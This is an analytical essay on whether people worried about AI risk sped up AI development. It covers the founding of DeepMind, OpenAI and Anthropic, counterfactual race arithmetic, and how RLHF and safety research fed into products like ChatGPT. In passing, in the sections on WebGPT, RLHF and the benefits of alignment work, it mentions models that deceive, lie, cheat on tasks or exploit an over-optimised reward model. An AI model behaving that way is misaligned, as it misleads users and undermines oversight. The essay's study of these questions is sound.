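The argument rests on two claims, that somebody will build the dangerous thing whether or not we do, and that we would build it more carefully. Most critics attack the second claim, since nearly every founder thinks of himself as the careful one. The first deserves as much suspicion, because people concerned about AI risk had helped build the rivals that others worried about. Altman was worried about Google, which owned DeepMind, but Shane Legg had given talks about the risks of AGI before he helped start DeepMind.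 Anthropic's most obvious rival was OpenAI, where Amodei had led the scaling of GPT-3. Ngo makes the same point about ChatGPT. He expects that its developers told themselves somebody else would release such a product if they didn't, and he observes that the people most likely to do so were also researchers who said they cared about alignment and justified their work in the same way.

When several groups hold this belief at once, acting on it can make it true. Suppose a company that cares only about profit has a 30 per cent chance of building a dangerous system in the next few years. Three cautious laboratories would each prefer that nobody build it, and each will join in only if it thinks someone else is more than 50 per cent likely to build it. If none expects the others to join, each sees a 30 per cent risk and stays out.

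Now suppose that each laboratory gives each of the other two an even chance of building the system. Each then puts the chance that nobody else builds it at 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 17.5 per cent, and the chance that the system is coming anyway at 82.5 per cent. All three start work, which makes the system close to certain. Afterwards, each laboratory can point to the other two as proof that it was right, and can truthfully say that dropping out alone would have changed very little. But if all three had stayed out, the system would probably not have appeared in those years.

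In *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, an earlier post in the same series, Ngo uses "jumping down the slippery slope" to describe people who regard an outcome as so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become a significant force pushing the world towards it. One reader who worked on AI safety agreed that people in the field had done this too much, but asked how far the worry should extend. He thought it shouldn't stop him from using ChatGPT or talking about superintelligence in public, which seems reasonable, since one more customer adds far less to the race than one more laboratory does.

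How much harm the belief does depends on how likely the company that was never afraid was to build the system anyway. If that chance had been 95 per cent instead of 30, the three laboratories would have been right about what was coming, and by joining in they would mostly have changed when the system was built and how carefully. Google's large language systems before 2020 suggest that the true chance was well above 30 per cent, but they don't show that Google would have released a chatbot to the public in 2022, or that anyone would have raced to answer it.

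### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) disputed the assumption that the world has to pursue a technology because it is valuable. She listed technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of babies. Two of her medical and biological examples hold up fairly well, though neither closely resembles AI.

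Grace wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The agency did have such a rule from 1979 to 2006. "Banned" is a little too strong, because the rule prohibited strep A material in only one class of bacterial vaccines, and at least one small trial began before the agency withdrew it. But researchers widely saw the rule as an obstacle. The commercial pressure against it was fairly weak, however, because most of the people who die of strep A live in poor countries, and a vaccine for them would probably make far less profit than a better chatbot.

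Her other example is recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments, and scientists complied. The following February, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. The halt lasted only months, and Asilomar changed how people did the work more than it changed when the products arrived. By 1978 researchers had bacteria producing human insulin.

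Grace's best evidence about dates may be penicillin, which nobody was trying to stop. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. If such a useful discovery could sit for eleven years, demand doesn't fix when a technology arrives. Somebody at Google might similarly have looked at Meena and moved on to something else.

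Her examples are also a problem for critics of the risk researchers. In the strep A and DNA cases, the people who were worried slowed the work down, and AI companies have paused some of their own training in 2026 for similar reasons. Without the people who feared AI, the field would have lacked OpenAI's founders, but also most of the people with a reason to slow it down.

### How many months?

Cottier made the most careful attempt to quantify any of this. He asked what arrival date experts would have predicted for a model like GPT-3 just before OpenAI revealed it, and combined three answers.

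| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computation | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The trend, allowing for unusually large models | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by one researcher who had trained large models | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is about 11 months, and Cottier gave a 90 per cent range of 5 to 17. He admitted that the range should probably be wider, because two of the estimates use the same data. The estimate with the most weight came from judging a graph by eye. The average also hides a large disagreement, since a model that came 25 months early would matter far more than one that came two months early, which would hardly matter.

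His estimate that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months is even less certain, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell whether the cause was inside knowledge, the published paper or the excitement that followed it. Adding the six months to the eleven would also count some of the acceleration twice, because the effects of a surprise and of a rival's response to it overlap.

Even if both figures were exact, they would cover only the effects of one model from one company. An estimate for all risk researchers would have to include DeepMind, ChatGPT and Anthropic, subtract any slowdown caused by the researchers' caution, and account for what they would have done with their careers instead. Guesses on discussion forums run from a few months to about four years, and none comes with a method that would let a sceptic check it. There is no sound estimate of the total, but for large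 language models around 2020, the evidence points to an acceleration of between a few months and two years. That is enough to make the first premise doubtful as a claim about speed.

There may be no single number for how much people who study AI risk changed the pace of AI. The essay *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never talked to Altman, Hinton never worried, and nobody founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Investment starts slowly, and most people first hear of language models in 2025, as dull office software. Then companies notice that scaling works, at a time when chips are far better and few people have thought about safety. By around 2027, that world has nearly caught up with forecasts for ours, and its progress is more abrupt.

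The writer says that none of this is evidence, and a different story could just as easily keep that world five years behind permanently. But the story shows why m, the number of months in the break-even formula, can't be treated as fixed. The delay in the imagined world would be more than two years if measured by the first popular chatbot, but might be close to zero if measured by the first dangerous system.

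## How warnings about AI helped to found the leading companies

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who said they feared AI. The steering claim could still be true if the founders would have gone into AI anyway and the warnings only affected how they talked about it. But critics think Yudkowsky and the people around him gave the founders the idea, introduced them to investors and, in Anthropic's case, supplied much of the early money. If they are right, that counts against the second premise, that what risk researchers say and do does little to speed up AI.

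Some links in this history are documented in records from the time, or people on opposite sides agree about them. Others are claimed only by someone who took part and may have a reason to say so. We can only guess what the founders would have done without the help, though some guesses are more plausible than others.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg knew Yudkowsky's ideas years before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. He contributed to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky set up in 2001 to discuss the singularity, including strategies to accelerate it. Legg later commented under Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong, where in 2011 he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century". The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the risk researchers, lists these contacts in *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, a 2024 article in Salon.

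Legg's contact with Yudkowsky is documented, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky made him want to build AGI. Legg has said that he formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Around that time he was also working for a New York start-up that was trying to build a thinking machine. He would probably have wanted to start something like DeepMind even if he had never heard of Yudkowsky.

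The critics have a better case on funding. In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis both spoke there in 2010. According to Torres, Hassabis then followed Thiel back to his mansion and asked him to fund the company, and Thiel gave $1.85 million. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI confirm in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that MIRI introduced the two founders to "their first major funder" at a conference it had organised. They list this among the effects that MIRI now regards with "ambivalence or regret". MIRI has no reason to invent a connection that embarrasses it, so we can treat the introduction as documented.

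It is harder to say whether DeepMind needed the introduction. Torres writes that without the summit the company might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". A delay is much easier to believe than outright failure, because Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021) describes the founders as already looking for a backer when they came to the summit, and they would presumably have kept looking. But very few investors in 2010 would have considered a company whose stated aim was AGI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in DeepMind the following year, had also come to the subject through Yudkowsky, whose blog posts had convinced him that AGI might threaten humanity. Without the people Yudkowsky had reached, DeepMind would have lacked two of its earliest backers. It seems reasonable to guess that this would have delayed the company by a year or two.

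Delaying DeepMind by a year would have delayed AI by less than a year, because the company wasn't the first to build large language models and its leaders long preferred other methods. DeepMind may have affected the pace of AI most by alarming the people who then started OpenAI.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders left better records, largely because one of them later sued the others. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 Altman recommended the same book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. So both Altman and Musk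 had certainly read the warnings before they started OpenAI later that year.

The lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* made public Altman's email about getting to AI before Google, along with other letters from the early years. In June 2015 Altman proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk agreed. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he thought its leaders wanted one mind to rule the world. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and another founder, Greg Brockman, reminded Musk that they had all wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and said that Musk's proposals for the company would let Musk become the dictator.

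Most of the fear in these letters is about who would control AI. Yudkowsky mainly warned that nobody would, because a superintelligence with the wrong aims would be just as deadly whether its owner was good or bad. The founders seem to have taken from the literature the idea that AGI was possible and would be enormously powerful, but they were less persuaded by its reasons not to build it. The warnings were still a cause of OpenAI, because they gave the founders some of their motive. But Yudkowsky didn't want this result, and the founders' fear of Google contributed as much to the company's founding as any book did.

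The case made another email public in 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. In it, Altman told OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 that something the company was considering would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and would also make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He was evidently thinking about how OpenAI's actions affected the number of its rivals. If he expected the launch of ChatGPT two months later to discourage them too, he was badly wrong.

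### Altman's remark and Yudkowsky's verdict

In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. In the post, which Smoking Robot reprints, Altman said that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

The part about DeepMind is true, as MIRI's own account shows. On the decision to start OpenAI, Altman is a good witness about his own motives, and his 2015 blog posts support him. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence must have come through Yudkowsky's writing or through other people. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than *anyone else* is conjecture at best, since it would put him ahead of Altman and the inventors of the transformer.

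Altman also had an interest in saying it. Yudkowsky was publicly accusing people like him of putting everyone's lives at risk, and that accusation is less persuasive if Yudkowsky started the race himself. Torres, who thinks Altman was right, still describes him as "partly trolling". Later that month Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, and TIME remarked that the two men made an unlikely pair.

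But Altman may also have meant it as a compliment. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding AGI up. OpenAI's essay on its plans for AGI, which came out the same month and appears on LessWrong as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, makes it plausible that he was at least partly sincere. According to the essay, many people at the company thought the safest path was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, because an early arrival would make coordination easier and a sudden leap in ability less likely. Anyone who believes this will see speeding up AGI as a service to humanity, so Altman wasn't admitting that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

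Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote in 2021 that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that everything else its founders had done with their lives was negligible by comparison. He complained that it had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people working on AI. If he is right about the harm and Altman is right about the cause, Yudkowsky's writing helped bring about what he would consider one of the worst events in history. He and Soares quote Altman's remark in their book, among the effects that MIRI has mixed feelings about, but they present it only as something Altman once claimed.

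In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a 2021 discussion on LessWrong, readers argued over how to judge the company. One reader described how OpenAI might have done harm. It had spread the view that AI research should be open to everyone, so any laboratory close to AGI would face more pressure to publish. It had also created a second leading laboratory, and two are harder to coordinate than one. And by publishing how well language models improve with size, it had attracted new competitors and investors. The reader conceded that most of this would presumably have happened eventually, but thought OpenAI had sped it up.

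Others doubted that there had been much cooperation to destroy. They thought any goodwill would have broken down anyway, because AI research was cheap compared with nuclear weapons, it moved fast, and the winner stood to gain a great deal. This doubt is reasonable, and nobody offered evidence from before 2015 to settle it. One reader suggested that OpenAI had given the world more time, because DeepMind had far more money and, if it had been the first to discover that bigger models work, could have gone on to AGI with less warning for everyone else.

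### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Their reasons for leaving are known mostly from their own accounts. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that, after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI came to believe that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that size alone would not make them safe. The group trusted one another and wanted to build a company around both beliefs. By this account, they left over safety and direction and did not object to building bigger models.

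Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who already worried about AI. According to Torres, Tallinn led the company's first investment round of $124 million and put in $25 million himself. Dustin Moskovitz also invested. He co-founded Facebook and is a large donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of Anthropic's first employees were effective altruists too. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's most famous donor, led a second round of $580 million, a few months before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

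OpenAI had also received money from the same circle, but much less. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Of the three companies, Anthropic has the best-documented links to people who worried about AI. It got its purpose, founders, many of its staff and most of its first money from them. Yet the money may have mattered less to Anthropic than Thiel's far smaller cheque did to DeepMind. By 2021 GPT-3 had shown what large models could do, and the people who had led the work on it could surely have found other investors. The fear of AI seems to have mattered more, because without it the founders would have had less reason to leave OpenAI and might have stayed and built the same models there.

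### Habryka, Cowen and Torres

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, so he had more reason than most to hope that the movement had done good. In January 2023, he and Ben Pace told tenants that they were closing the shared office they ran in Berkeley, which many people working on AI risk had used. In those messages, which Habryka and Pace (2023) later published, Habryka wrote that the movement had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world without any of these companies, though he was quite uncertain. He also felt that the movement had had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that AGI would arrive much sooner because of it.

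Habryka gave two main reasons. Learning about the danger seemed to have made people want to race toward AGI, when it should have made them hesitate. And people who feared AGI had done a very substantial share of the work that brought it closer, which suggested to him that AI would have moved more slowly without them. The second reason doesn't show this by itself, because the fear of AI may have attracted talented people who would otherwise have gone into AI for the money or the fun of it. In that case, they could have done a large share of the work without speeding AI up much. Habryka acknowledged that the movement might just attract people who are clever or open to strange ideas, but he thought this explanation somewhat less likely.

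He also admitted that he felt alienated by how professional his community had become, and that this might be affecting his judgement. The collapse of FTX a few weeks earlier had badly shaken his trust in the movement. He described Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of capabilities research so that the good guys would have influence when AI became dangerous. He thought this could work, but only if the company's leaders were trustworthy, and he could judge their character only slightly better than that of FTX's leaders. If Anthropic's leaders weren't trustworthy, the movement had only added another company to the race.

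The economist Tyler Cowen welcomes progress in AI, so he was pleased by the same passage and could see success in what Habryka regretted. In *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he called the movement's influence "truly remarkable" and congratulated it. He argued that interest in funding safety can't be separated from progress in AI, because there would be little interest in safety if AI weren't advancing. He also called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists, because he expected talk of doom to put national security officials in charge of AI and doubted that they would slow it down.

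Torres agrees with Cowen about the acceleration but thinks it was a disaster. Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up the race than the "AI doomers", who now expect governments to take their advice on the problem they created. Torres compares them to a man who drills a hole in a boat and then says that everyone will drown unless he becomes captain. According to Torres, many of them acted as they did because they believed that someone else would build AGI if they didn't.

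Torres goes further than the evidence in suggesting that there probably wouldn't be an AGI race without the doomers. Google had built language systems before GPT-3, which counts against this claim, as it did against Hao's claim about OpenAI. The introductions and investments Torres describes are real and help explain why particular companies started when they did, but they are much weaker evidence that no other company would have started a race a few years later.

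Habryka, Cowen and Torres agree on most of the history and differ mainly about whether to be sorry, pleased or angry about it, which makes the history more believable. They also agree that the effect was large, but these are three informed guesses, because none of them tried to calculate how much later AI would have come without the warnings.

### Would other owners have been worse?

Defenders of the movement can accept nearly all of this and still say the movement did good. They can give the reason Anthropic gives for its own existence, that it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than careless ones. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, another LessWrong essay, supports slowing AI down now but leans against going back in time to prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. One reason is that when AGI is near, more students go into safety research and have real systems to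 study.

Anyone who replies that the companies have better owners because of the warnings admits that the warnings influenced who built AI. That fits the steering claim only if the worse owners would have built it at about the same time. If they would have taken five years longer, the movement gave the world more careful owners but five fewer years to prepare.

It also matters whether the owners stayed careful, and so far the record is mixed. People who start a company because they are afraid of AI can still lose control of the company, or stop being afraid. Google, the company Altman was so anxious to beat, bought DeepMind, the laboratory Legg had founded, in 2014. OpenAI began as a non-profit and then created a business to raise money. In an interview for her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey suggested to him that this change seemed to have brought about the arms race OpenAI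 had wanted to avoid. He mostly equivocated, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Musk signed an open letter in early 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI.

In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the existing companies in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He argued that removing any one of them would slow AI by less than 10 per cent. The staff would probably move to rivals and the cloud providers would find other customers, so the leading project might even speed up. The most careful laboratory would also stop competing and lose its influence over the others.

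That seems plausible for 2026, when several companies have comparable models. It is much less convincing for 2010, when almost nobody would fund AGI, or for 2015. Alexander also considers removing only one company while the others carry on, but the movement is accused of helping to start all three. As with Parfit's gunmen, the fact that the others would have produced the same result doesn't excuse any one of them.

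### Crediting the movement with the safety effort

Another reply is that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with everything else it started. This argument came up in 2026 in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a LessWrong post by Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to bring more people into the field. A reader objected that if this kind of work led to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, it had probably done much more harm than good so far.

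Habryka was one of the people who made this reply. He pointed out that the movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons, and that people now turn to it to understand what is happening. He thought this might outweigh the acceleration, but said it was "pretty plausible" that the total was still negative, so he had not abandoned the regrets of 2023.

Bergal was more confident. She doubted that a world without the movement would have gained much useful time. In her view, it would have faced the same dangers "more blindly", with fewer people who had thought about them. She also expected new recruits to speed up AI far less than the early ones had, because so much money and talent now comes from people with no interest in the risks.

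Her strongest evidence is that the movement changes careers. In 2023 her team surveyed people who worked on large-scale risks or seemed likely to, and 60 per cent named a programme or organisation the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, was in his first week at university in 2015 when someone handed him *Superintelligence*. He later took part in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

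But the survey can't show that the careers did good overall. Some of the respondents worked for AI companies, so the 60 per cent figure partly measures how well the movement supplies those companies with staff. Bergal's team also gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and she wrote the post to persuade people to do this kind of work.

Other readers tried to answer the question by counting people. One imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that adds 500 to each side. The number of capabilities researchers for every safety researcher would fall from ten to seven, even though half of the graduates had gone to work on making AI more powerful. A commenter who called MATS graduates "our alumni" said that eight of them work in safety for each one who works in capabilities, a much better split than the imagined programme's.

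Such ratios are reassuring about the typical graduate, but Legg, Altman and Amodei were not typical readers of warnings about AI. If one recruit in a thousand starts a company that brings AGI forward by a year, the other 999 have to make up for that year over their careers. Habryka judges programmes more by where people end up. He thinks programmes are harmful if they put people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, and good if they put people where their main job is to help others understand what is going on.

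## Whether safety research makes AI more capable

A safety researcher can speed up AI by inventing something that makes models work better. The most important example so far is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. People worried about AI did much of the early work on RLHF, and companies later used it to turn raw language models into products.

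### How RLHF works

Some goals, such as a good backflip, are hard to define, but most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In 2017 the safety researcher Paul Christiano and co-authors including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike used choices like these to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the software did.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3. It was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, which hired 40 contractors to write and judge answers and called the result InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

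1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. For a set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers that the models had produced. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

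In the usual version of the second step, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 per cent. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score any number of new answers, so the third step needs no human labels. Some newer methods drop the reward model and learn directly from the preferences, as *InstructionCP* (2024) notes.

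The same procedure can serve both safety and sales, because the model learns whatever the contractors prefer. OpenAI wanted answers that were helpful, honest and harmless. A customer who asks for a product description wants it to be helpful and usually honest, and the company needs it to be harmless to avoid a scandal. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. In the data for the reward model, about 46 per cent of their requests were for new text and 11 per cent for brainstorming. The researchers were therefore measuring alignment largely by how well the model did what customers asked.

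By that measure it worked very well. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion. The small model presumably knew far less, but GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page rather than to do what somebody asks, so its users had trouble getting at what it knew. RLHF at first made the models worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced this loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

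InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. In tasks where it was supposed to stick to a given text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, but did no better on tests of bias. The method that produced these modest gains also gave OpenAI a much better product.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

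Richard Ngo thinks safety research has repeatedly made AI more capable. In *What just happened?*, he argues that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has therefore lost most of its meaning.

RLHF depends on human judgement, so it will fail when models become much better than the people judging them. People can compare two summaries of a news article, but they may be unable to compare two proofs or two large computer programs. By about 2018, three researchers had proposed ways around this problem, known as scalable oversight. Christiano wanted to combine many systems that each imitate a person, Geoffrey Irving wanted two AIs to argue in front of a human judge, and Leike wanted AIs to help people evaluate other AIs. They justified RLHF as the first step. According to Ngo, they mostly never took the next step, and the engineering they did in the meantime was very close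 to what a far-sighted person who only wanted more powerful AI would have done.

The safety researchers also had a reason to want bigger models. Amodei told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about their values. Irving recalled that the team had struggled to get the early models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". But Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. Studying RLHF therefore didn't require building the largest model possible, although some of the people who studied it thought it did.

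In January 2020 OpenAI published what became known as the scaling-laws paper, in which Jared Kaplan, Amodei and their co-authors showed that a language model's performance improves predictably with its size, training data and computing power. Anyone planning a large model could now estimate how well it would perform for a given budget. Ngo credits the paper with making academic researchers take AGI more seriously. He had also criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold it back, but he withdrew this after readers supplied new evidence. One reader wrote that OpenAI had withheld the results for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publication. The correction makes Amodei look more cautious, but it doesn't change the paper's effect after publication.

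The next project was WebGPT, which let a language model search the internet. John Schulman was working on it at OpenAI by 2021, and Ngo, who was there at the time, remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Ngo calls WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it had the same question-and-answer format and training with human feedback, but no unreliable browser. Another OpenAI researcher commented on Ngo's essay that he had told everyone involved that the honesty argument was bad. That argument does seem weak, since a deceptive model can mislead people even with good sources.

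At DeepMind, Irving followed Gopher with Sparrow, a chatbot his team trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title presented the work as a way to improve the alignment of dialogue agents, and the work later helped DeepMind build Gemini, Google's main line of models. Demis Hassabis had expected RLHF to be too simple to succeed. He later said the raw models weren't very compelling to talk to, and added, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He is a good witness because he ran a rival laboratory and had no stake in the reputation of OpenAI's safety team.

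Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described an assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper criticized most alignment research for being speculative or dealing with narrow systems, and proposed to tackle the problem directly. To do that, Anthropic needed a capable general assistant, so it built one. Ngo finds it absurd that Anthropic described building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment, but it's hard to see how anybody could have tested whether an assistant was honest without having one. Ngo does give Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude until after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's later "constitutional AI" method replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from another AI, which made the process cheaper and, in Ngo's view, moved further from the original aim of letting people check what AI does.

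Ngo finds it suspicious that safety researchers at all three companies built large language models and then added RLHF. Some of them had argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning agents, but then they trained language models by reinforcement. The companies' shared approach is only weak evidence that it was the obvious thing to do and that others would have done the same, because Irving and Amodei had both come from OpenAI and Leike worked at all three.

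The pattern is also much easier to see now than it was at the time. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky, who seldom praises the companies, had welcomed a follow-up paper that used RLHF to train models to write summaries. He liked that the researchers had recognised that the method breaks down if a model is trained too hard to score well on the reward model, and had measured how soon this happens. Ngo replied that this made him somewhat more inclined to think RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

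### The charge against Anthropic's founders

Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the scaling-laws paper, and Amodei's team also built GPT-3. Some critics conclude that the founders were speeding up AI all along while giving safety as the reason, and that nothing they have done since can make up for the lost time.

Most of the evidence comes from Hao's *Empire of AI*. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that its lead would give it time to make them safe. Many of his colleagues doubted that a model on 10,000 chips would work, at a time when people considered a few dozen a lot, and some wanted to scale more gradually. An enlarged GPT-2 had already helped win over Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft against its first investment in OpenAI, and that investment supplied the chips for GPT-3.

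The plan could only work if OpenAI kept its lead, but OpenAI did much to give that lead away. Within six months of the scaling-laws paper, it had publicly described GPT-3 and begun offering access to it. Researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies noticed and asked for similar resources.

The critics guess that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have taken at least a few years longer, a delay well above Cottier's estimate for GPT-3. Hao's account makes their guess somewhat more believable, because executives at Google and Meta were much slower than their researchers to pursue large models. Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool computing for one giant model, and Meta's leaders weren't interested either, until ChatGPT frightened both companies.

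The charge puts too much of the blame on one group. Ilya Sutskever wanted a huge model to test his own ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project he could. Dario Amodei might have lost if he had argued for patience, but he argued for speed and won, so Anthropic's founders can hardly claim that they only tried to steer AI development.

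### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

In 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, without a reward model. If so, his method can't have sped up AI much. Ngo calls these arguments "very suspect" and says Oliver Habryka has explained why. Ngo also complains that the first version of the defence didn't mention ChatGPT.

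Ngo's main evidence against Christiano is the InstructGPT result, but he misreports it. The sentence he quotes says that a much smaller model beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. Ngo says the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. That would be strong evidence against Christiano, because supervised fine-tuning is the kind of imitation Christiano thought would have been enough. The confusion probably comes from a chart in the paper that uses the fine-tuned model as its baseline.

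Ouyang and colleagues did report a fairer comparison, in which the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only by imitation about 73 per cent of the time. So RLHF added substantially to what imitation had achieved, and a weaker form of Ngo's point still holds. The evaluator Beth Barnes suspects that the model had learned the tastes of the people who judged it. But in a preliminary test, new contractors whose judgements had not been used in training preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did.

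A preference of 73 per cent still doesn't show how many people would have used a chatbot without RLHF. Christiano was imagining good conversations, and if OpenAI had had no other method, it might have collected far more and better examples than it used in 2022. Ngo also mentions Sydney, the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and was notoriously unhinged. But Sydney became famous within days, so a rude and erratic ChatGPT might still have started a race.

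Customers and regulators would probably have forced any company that released a chatbot to train it to behave. This weakens the charge that Christiano's group sped up AI, because somebody with no interest in AI risk would soon have needed a method like his. But by the consistency test, it also limits the credit the group can claim. If commercial pressure would have produced RLHF a year later, the group sped up AI by at most a year and can take credit for at most a year of better-behaved chatbots.

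### Counting the benefits

Sam Marks was probably the person Ngo most needed to persuade. In a reply to *What just happened?*, Marks wrote that he leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and was a central example of the people Ngo wanted to change course. His team works on honesty, oversight and ways to audit a model's alignment, according to his MATS profile, *Sam Marks*.

Marks conceded that many of Ngo's examples had made AI more valuable and so drawn in investment. He also recognised himself in Ngo's account of Christiano and said he would have made the same choices. But he thought it was almost unavoidable that safety research would make AI more valuable, because a chatbot that lies, ignores instructions or cheats on a task is a worse product for the same reason that it is less safe. Even research on deeper problems is likely to produce methods that make today's models behave better.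 He therefore called the fact that alignment work had sped up AI "far from decisive", since Ngo had assumed that the work's benefits were close to zero.

Marks then listed three ways things could be worse. Today's models could do a great deal of damage, but mostly they don't try to. They also tend to reason in ordinary language before they act, so people can monitor their reasoning. And they can help with work that is hard to grade, such as investigating why another model misbehaved. We might instead have ended up with AI that was very good at making money and useless for everything else. He thought that building AI out of language models had probably contributed to all three.

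Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck. Marks accepted that luck had played a large part. The three benefits are not equally good evidence for alignment research. Models reason in words largely because they learned from human writing. Their restraint is easier to credit to safety work, since companies train them to refuse harmful requests, though paying customers also want it.

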